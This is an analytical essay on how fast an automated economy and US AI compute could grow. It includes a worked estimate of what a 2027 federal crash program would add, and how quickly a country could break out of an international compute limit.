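*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving who writes as djbinder, calculates the fastest rate at which the whole economy could reproduce itself if robots and AI did all the work. The calculation combines American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with data on the buildings and machines each industry needs and how fast they wear out. The paper makes almost no use of historical analogies.

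Suppose an economy has only one industry, in which $100 worth of machines can make $60 worth of new machines a year, after replacing those that wear out. If every new machine goes straight to work, the stock of machines grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year. Its doubling time is ln 2 divided by that rate, or about 1.2 years.

The table gives doubling times for the full calculation, and each row adds a complication to the one above. "Emergency" means staffing every plant around the clock, with pauses for maintenance and tool changes, which djbinder likens to wartime mobilization.

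| Assumption | Plants used as now | Emergency use | No pauses at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Mining and fuel become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

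The emergency column is more demanding than anything American industry achieved in the war. Even at its busiest, the typical aircraft plant used only about half its round-the-clock capacity. Robots could plausibly do better, since they don't need sleep or weekends.

The calculation assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Delays of six months and two years would reduce the growth rate under emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, before allowing for costlier fuel or consumption, and the economy would double in about a year and a half. Generating all electricity from solar panels with batteries would have about the same effect, reducing the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, because panels and batteries need more capital than fossil-fuel plants.

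These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, and the American economy is far from that. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 percent of output to about 17 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 percent to almost 7. djbinder finds that the change would take several years. The war is a useful comparison, because transport equipment other than cars rose from 2 to 21 percent of manufacturing output between 1941 and 1944. But the government did this partly by banning new cars and building factories at public expense.

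American tank production doubled in 5.6 months, faster than the year or two per doubling for robots and factories, but tank makers could draw on other industries and a whole economy of robots and factories could not. A better wartime comparison is American manufacturing as a whole, whose output took four years to double after 1940. With emergency use and some consumption, djbinder's automated economy would grow nearly twice as fast as wartime manufacturing did.

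The estimate depends on robots being able to do every job in the economy at a reasonable price. djbinder assumes $30,000 per robot body, but finds that if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time under emergency use would rise only from about 0.9 to 1.5 years, before accounting for the other complications. djbinder therefore argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. Wartime production figures cannot settle that disagreement, because every wartime factory still needed people.

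## What would a crash AI program gain after one, two and four years?

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a president orders the fastest possible expansion of American AI capacity, with ample money and today's legal powers. Within weeks, the program could take over accelerators that companies already use and control about twice as much compute as the largest AI developer. Adding to the national total would take much longer. On the assumptions below, the United States would have about 7 percent more compute after one year than it would have had without the program, 14 percent more after two and 17 percent more after four.

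### The stock of compute and its expected growth

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts compute in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most common accelerator of 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as a year earlier, and data centres were running 12 to 16 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

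The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. On that trend, total sales would pass 50 million by the end of 2026, with about 40 million running. The number running may be higher. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts the 60 or so largest sites at 12 million in July, including some capacity still under construction, and equates this to 27 percent of the world's deployed compute, which implies a total of about 44 million.

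About 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The example therefore starts with 30 million H100-equivalents running in the United States, though 25 to 45 million is plausible. The percentage gains don't depend on the starting number.

The gains from a crash program depend on how fast the stock of compute would grow without one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, predicts that growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, because ASML cannot build EUV machines fast enough. It measures growth in gigawatts, but newer chips do more computation per watt, so H100-equivalents should grow somewhat faster. The example assumes growth of 2.3-fold in 2027, 1.9-fold in 2028, 1.6-fold in 2029 and 1.4-fold in 2030. American compute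 would then grow about tenfold in four years without a government order.

### What reassignment gives in weeks

Orders to a handful of companies would reach most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at that time, probably the most of any developer, and that the five leading developers together were using about 6.1 million. OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. If it quadrupled again in 2026, OpenAI would start 2027 with about 7 million. A program that took half of American compute would have 15 million, about twice as much. With a quarter it would roughly match OpenAI, and with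 three-quarters it would have about three times as much.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) likewise estimated that pooling American compute would give the largest project four to five times its previous compute. That figure assumes the project takes all American compute, including the chips that run search engines, advertising and hospital software.

The gain for research alone would be larger. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users, so it could double its research compute if it stopped serving its billion or so users. A program that used all 15 million chips for research would have about four times as much research compute as OpenAI.

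A crash program could not put all the available chips into one training run, because such a run needs fast links between chips and most compute is outside the largest sites. Scattered chips are better suited to running many small experiments or many copies of an existing model. Berg and Ho also note that developers test a much larger model in stages, and extra chips do little to shorten a series of tests that must run in order.

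### What the program could add in four years

Most of the accelerators due in 2027 already have buyers, but the program could get them into service sooner or keep some that would have gone abroad. Installation takes weeks to months after delivery, and the cloud company CoreWeave cut it from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. Keeping chips at home would increase the American total but not the world's, and the allies who lost them make much of the memory and machinery the program would need.

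Shipments of a single product can grow very quickly. Josh You finds in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the total computing power of the Google accelerators Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful designs. But Google's chips compete with Nvidia's for the same wafers and packaging, so a jump in one company's shipments is weak evidence of how fast total shipments can rise.

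By the second year, the program would also have accelerators made on wafers diverted from phones and computers. Shortages of memory and packaging would limit this gain at first, and the example assumes it adds about 15 percent to deliveries from January 2028. The long-run limit is much higher. Enverus, an energy consultancy, estimates that AI chips took only 20 to 25 percent of the world's EUV printing in 2025. Moving another tenth of the world total to AI would raise output by 40 to 50 percent if packaging kept up. Most of the machines, however, are in Taiwan and South Korea.

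New data centres could be ready in time for these chips. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months as the fastest time so far for a frontier data centre, and 12 months as the fastest planned time for one that draws a gigawatt.

Power is a more serious problem. Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need only 7.4 gigawatts. Scaling up from OpenAI's reported 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million gives about 15 gigawatts for the 27 million, even if efficiency improves by 40 percent a year for two years. The 18 million that the example adds by the end of 2028 would then need about 10 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's average use. Large transformers ordered in January 2027 would not arrive until mid-2029, so the program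 would have to take some equipment from other customers.

New fabs would contribute last, because one ordered in January 2027 would reach full output between 2030 and 2032. The example uses these assumptions, which are judgements based on the evidence above:

| Assumption | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved in installing chips | Half a month | None to one month |
| Share of chips bound for countries other than China that stay in the United States, for two years | 25% | 0–50% |
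| Extra deliveries from diverted production, from January 2028 | 15% | 5–40% |
| Extra deliveries in 2030 from new fabs | 5% | 0–20% |

The next table gives the results in millions of H100-equivalents running in the United States, with ranges in brackets.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without a program | 70 (55–80) | 130 (85–180) | 300 (145–610) |
| Faster installation | 2.5 (0–5) | 3 (0–7) | 4 (0–8) |
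| Chips kept from export | 2.5 (0–5) | 6 (0–12) | 6 (0–12) |
| Diverted production | Almost none | 9 (3–24) | 35 (12–92) |
| New fabs | None | None | 5 (0–18) |
| Total gain | 5 (0–10) | 18 (3–43) | 50 (12–130) |
| Gain over expected growth | 7% (0–14%) | 14% (2–33%) | 17% (4–43%) |
| Time gained | 1 month | 3 months | 6 to 7 months |

Ordinary commercial growth could be slow or fast, and by the end of 2030 the difference between the two is 465 million H100-equivalents, more than nine times the central estimate of what the program adds. A foreign government trying to predict American capacity in 2030 would therefore learn more from ASML's deliveries than from the wording of a presidential order.

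H100-equivalents may also understate what newer chips can do. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A program could gain something by favouring chips that suit its work.

### Why more money would buy little

American defense spending peaked at roughly 40 percent of GDP in 1943 and 1944. Epoch AI expects worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3 percent of American GDP. Berg and Ho put peak spending at 0.4 percent of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for NASA during the Apollo program.

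Wartime spending on new factories is a better comparison for AI investment than the 40 percent figure, which includes soldiers' pay, food, fuel and weapons. As a share of GDP, Gropman's figures for factory construction come to about 2 percent in 1940, a little over 3 percent in 1941 and 5 percent in 1942. AI investment is therefore near the 1941 level, although much of it pays for chips made in Asia and some of it comes from companies outside the United States.

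In July 2025 Berg and Ho projected that a national project in the United States could pool 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Private spending had probably given the country that many by the end of 2026.

If the president added another 3 percent of GDP to AI spending, most of it would at first go into higher prices. Suppose chipmakers can deliver ten million accelerators next year and buyers have $400 billion to spend on them, or $40,000 each. If the government brings another $400 billion and the factories still make ten million, the average price rises to $80,000. The government would get five million accelerators that would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

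*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that an H100 chip costs more to rent than it did several years ago, although computing hardware normally loses value quickly. Some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. It was already running its 3-nanometre lines at or above their planned limit, partly by putting off maintenance, and customers had booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028.

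Money would raise chip production more in 2030 than in 2027. A government could promise to buy the output of new fabs and memory plants even if the AI boom ended, as the Defense Plant Corporation did for machine tools. Chipmakers might need that promise, according to CNAS, because they expanded after the pandemic to meet orders that turned out to include many duplicates, and because earlier slumps helped reduce the number of large memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three.

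### Has part of the delay already passed?

The buildup since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 resembles the defense period of 1939 to 1941 in that companies have been building data centres, training staff and placing large orders before any emergency. British and French orders gave American aircraft makers a similar early start. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

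But CNAS finds that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in both 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. AI companies got more chips in those years largely by outbidding phone and computer makers for existing capacity, and AI now takes most of the world's output of DRAM, the standard working memory. In their reliance on existing capacity, 2023 and 2024 resemble 1940, when idle workers and machines let the United States start rearming while still making cars. The investment that will raise chip output in 2027 and 2028 began in earnest only in 2025 and 2026.

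For data centres, the country is roughly where it was in December 1941, with many sites finished or well advanced. For chips, it is closer to the spring of 1941, when the money was committed but most of the new plants had yet to produce much.

The head start helps the president less than it helped Roosevelt. In 1942 the government owned many of the new plants or was their only customer, so it gained directly as they opened. Private customers have already claimed the output of the fabs now under construction, and that output is part of the 300 million expected by 2030 in the example even without a crash program.

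Market prices have also already cut some of the consumer production that a curtailment order would restrict. Analysts quoted by CNAS expected memory shortages to reduce sales of personal computers by 11 percent and of phones by 13 percent in 2026. A president could not divert supplies that those industries have already given up.

### Breakout from a limit on compute

A government that had agreed to limit AI could try to expand in the same ways, but its speed would depend on what the agreement had left in place. The estimates in the table assume that if the chip industry is idle or dismantled, no usable stock of accelerators remains. They also assume that the ratio of a year's output at full capacity to the old stock is the same as it will be in 2027.

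| When the country leaves | First large gain | Time to match the stock it had before | Closest wartime case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and fabs still running | Weeks | No rebuilding needed; could double in about 9 months | Car industry in 1942 |
| Fabs idle but intact | 9 months to 2 years | 1½ to 3 years | Carmakers returning to cars in 1945 |
| Fabs dismantled | 3 to 5 years if toolmakers survive | 4 to 6 years, perhaps more than 10 if they don't | Tank industry in 1940 |

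With chips and fabs already running, the country has a large industry that it would only need to redirect, as Detroit switched to war production after the ban on new cars. The switch would be faster than Detroit's because accelerators don't need retooling.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends such an agreement, Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 while compute keeps growing. Chip factories would keep running under audit, and 98.5 percent of chips would be in monitored sites, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Supporters think bigger models with human-readable reasoning are safer than more efficient models without it.

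Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that every chip added during the pause makes a breakout faster. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes AI-driven research progress about five times as fast, so a breakout that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. The logic is sound, but the growth rate is doubtful. Compute would have to grow fivefold a year until 2033, more than twice the current rate estimated by Europe 2031, and EUV supply is likely to slow growth.

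*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same problem as a race between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of a pause, but only 5.7 months after two years of growing compute. In the model, an agreement fails once the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. That happens after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

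Those dates rest on invented values for what each country gains and loses, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months. If it grew 2.5-fold a year instead, two years of growth would take three, and the time to respond would shrink more slowly. Plan A's five-year pause would still be a severe test.

Destroying a country's chips but leaving its fabs intact would gain little time at present. In the example, American data centres start 2027 with 30 million H100-equivalents and add 40 million during the year. At that rate, a country that lost every accelerator could replace them in nine months. Forethought therefore argues that any plan to punish a violator by destroying its data centres would have to include its fabs. The argument weakens as growth slows. If the stock grew by only 40 percent a year, as the example assumes for 2030, replacing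 it at the same rate of output would take two and a half years.

Idle fabs would take longer to produce anything. Chipmakers would have to recalibrate the machines and rehire people who had found other work, and the first wafers would then take three or four months. No one has restarted an advanced fab after a shutdown of several years, so the range of nine months to two years is a guess. It allows less time than TSMC is taking to equip and start its second Arizona fab, because the machines would already be in place. Carmakers faced a similar task in 1945, after more than three years without making cars. They built about 2.1 million in 1946, down from 3.8 million in 1941, partly because of strikes and steel shortages.

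A restart would also be hard to hide. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down, and the same methods could reveal a restart. It also proposes watching for new fabs and restricting EUV machines. These measures would matter most once the old fabs were gone.

A country with dismantled fabs would resemble the United States of 1940, which made 331 tanks that year and had to build most of its tank industry from scratch. The country might face a harder task, because Chrysler could buy steel, engines and machine tools from working industries and had drawings of an existing tank. If an agreement had also closed ASML's factories and scattered its engineers, the country would have to recreate ASML's lithography machines before it could equip a fab. Even if only the fabs had been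 dismantled, the United States would need Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean help to recover quickly.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and give up its AI infrastructure. Finke recommends four months' notice, the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider that had just acquired enough chips. Either period would give other countries useful warning about a state that had to restart its fabs. But a state with millions of accelerators running could reassign them within weeks of deciding to cheat, and it would have no reason to give notice.
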